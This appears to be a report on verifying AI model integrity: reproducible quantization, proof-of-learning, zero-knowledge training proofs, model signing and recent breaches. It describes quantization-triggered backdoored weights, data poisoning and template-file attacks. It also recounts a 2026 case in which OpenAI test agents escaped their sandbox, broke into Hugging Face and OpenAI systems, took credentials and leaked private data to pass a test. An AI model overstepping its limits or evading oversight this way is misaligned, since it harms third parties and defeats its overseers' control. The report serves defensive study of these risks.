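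The score of zero makes the situation look worse than it is. GGUF has no field for the settings of the machine that did the compression, so no file could have passed that part of the test. For 148 of the 198, the main ingredients were available. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight compressed files from four of the collections. The publishers' descriptions omitted a compiler setting that affects rounding and, for some models, the exact recipe for compressing each part. With those details, the researchers reproduced seven of the eight exactly on one common type of processor. They also found a compiler setting that gave identical results on every machine they tested and made the model's predictions only about 0.06 per cent worse.

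A second party could therefore check the compression step with little effort if publishers recorded slightly more information. The check would expose anyone who tampered with a model while compressing it, but it has to be exact. When Liu and Tsai used statistics to tell tampering from harmless rounding differences, changes to as many as 0.2 per cent of the weights could escape notice, which is 16 million weights in a model with 8 billion.

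Rebuilding a compressed model from the original weights and checking for an exact match also fails if somebody tampered with the original. Researchers have designed weights that behave normally at full precision and misbehave once compressed. Compressing those weights again would reproduce the harmful copy, so the check would pass, and an auditor who tested only the full-precision weights might see nothing wrong.

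### Proving what went into a model

A verifier could ask the trainer for evidence of what happened during a run instead of repeating the whole run. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed this in 2021 and called it proof-of-learning. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes the aim as proving that a particular training process took place, which a hash of the final model cannot do. The trainer keeps checkpoints and a record of the data. The verifier repeats a few stretches of the training and accepts the evidence if its weights are close enough to the recorded ones.

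The weak point is that the verifier has to allow for the small rounding differences that occur even in honest training runs, and a cheat can try to hide inside that allowance. Fang, Jia and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the original proposal, titled their 2023 follow-up *Proof-of-Learning Is Currently More Broken Than You Think*. Two more proposals for verifying training, *OVIG* and *SciCheck*, appeared in 2026.

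Cryptography offers a stricter approach. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a calculation is correct without revealing the private data in it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit, in which a developer commits to a dataset and a set of weights and proves that training on the dataset produced the weights. An auditor can later ask questions about the hidden data and get answers with proofs. The survey presents proofs of training as prototypes, and their slow speed is one reason. Liu and Sharma mention a method that takes just under a second per training step for a model with 10 million parameters, but a model with a trillion parameters is 100,000 times as large.

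Liu and Sharma's own method gives up some certainty to save time:

1. Before and after every training step, it calculates a short fingerprint of the weights, and it also fingerprints the batch of data.
2. It adds the fingerprints to a signed log. Each entry depends on the one before, so nobody can alter an old entry without breaking the chain.
3. It repeats some randomly chosen steps to check that the recorded data really produced the recorded change.
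4. A verifier checks the log and confirms that the final weights belong to it.

Random checks are likely to catch extensive cheating but unlikely to catch a single false step. If the system repeated one step in a hundred at random, it would miss a single false step 99 per cent of the time, but it would miss all of 500 false steps less than 1 per cent of the time. The log should also reveal a replaced checkpoint, because the fingerprint after one step would not match the fingerprint before the next.

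Liu and Sharma tested the method on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. At the largest size, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. Those increases are small enough to be practical if they hold for models hundreds of times larger. Another weakness of the fast version is that it relies on a disguised program that runs on the trainer's own computers. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can neither forge the program's behaviour nor modify it unnoticed, but that assumption might not hold against an intelligence service that had taken over those computers.

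The method is also meant to catch a trainer who lies about the data. A developer in SolarWinds' position would be telling the truth as far as it knew, and its log would correctly record that it had trained on the poisoned documents. The log would be more useful once investigators had identified a poisoned document, because they could then check which models had been trained on it and warn the people using them.

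### Signing and provenance records in 2026

Simpler tools are already in use. *Sentry* (2025) explains how Sigstore, a system for signing ordinary software, ties each signature to the signer's online account and records it in a public log. A developer can watch the log for signatures under its account that it did not make. The OpenSSF Model Signing specification builds on Sigstore, with a signature that covers the hash of every file in a model's folder.

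Provenance records have spread from software to models. In software, SLSA is a widely used framework for them, and *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) counts SolarWinds among the incidents that prompted such safeguards. Two formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have versions that list a model's datasets and components. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) cautions against automatically treating these kinds of records as proof that a system is safe.

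Banerjee and Aarne propose that developers record each training document's web address and date, every change they made to it and, if a model wrote it, which model. Investigators could then trace a poisoned document to its source and look for others from the same place. But the record would not reveal whether a document is harmful. If a state posted poisoned text on a public website, the entry for that text would still be accurate.

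Adoption of model signing is uneven. Nvidia signs the models in its own catalogue, but a signature only protects a company if someone checks it, and according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), companies that download models still have to do that by hand.

Publishers also often leave the files that accompany a model's weights unsigned. These usually include settings files and a template that arranges the user's message in the form the model expects. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that works through these files. Signing the complete release and checking it whenever the model runs would prevent the attack, but the study finds that this is rare on open model-sharing sites.

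### Intrusions in 2025 and 2026

Intruders reached AI companies and their suppliers in this period. In November 2025 OpenAI disclosed a breach at Mixpanel, which supplied it with web analytics. The intruder copied names, email addresses and other account details of some of OpenAI's business customers, but Mixpanel's systems held no models.

In May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found a fake copy of a small OpenAI model on Hugging Face. A program packaged with it installed software that stole information from Windows computers, so the attackers didn't need to give the model itself a hidden behaviour. Press reports linked the fake to Silver Fox, a Chinese hacking group, but that link doesn't show that the Chinese government ordered it.

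The most serious case was the breach of Hugging Face itself in July 2026. Developers worldwide download base models and datasets from the site, so anyone who could change its files might reach many products at once. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder got in through the data-processing system, where a malicious dataset exploited two flaws to run its own code. The intruder then collected passwords and keys and spread to several groups of servers. AI agents carried out the whole operation in many thousands of actions, and Hugging Face did not yet know whose agents they were.

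The agents that broke into Hugging Face turned out to be OpenAI's. OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it was testing how well several models could break into software, with weaker safeguards than its public products have. Agents that were stuck on their tasks got out of their isolated test environment and looked for the answers on other companies' systems. According to OpenAI, no human directed the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were escaping. No state was responsible, but the agents used much the same methods as a state's hackers might.

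Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with public models or datasets, and it verified that its own published software was clean. But OpenAI says the agents had found 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials that would have let them change files, and that some agents copied private test data into a public dataset. The agents were trying to pass a test and had nothing to gain from altering anyone's model.

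The agents also got into OpenAI's own research systems. They took administrator control of the internal service that test environments download software from, and later of a group of servers that ran virtual machines for research. OpenAI says they used the download service to exchange messages and reach the internet. A state with the same control might instead have tampered with the software it supplied, which would have resembled the SolarWinds attack. The first unauthorised message dates from 12 May, and an internal team noticed some of the activity in late May, but OpenAI did not connect it to the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July.

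None of these accounts describes altered weights, but they cover only intrusions that somebody noticed. The attack log for the agents at Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 events. An intruder who only wanted to add a few hundred documents to a dataset would leave far less to find. Users of a site like Hugging Face also have to rely largely on the site's own investigation. They could check for themselves that a downloaded model was unaltered if its publisher had signed every file with a key that the site does not hold, but they would still have to trust the publisher's training data.
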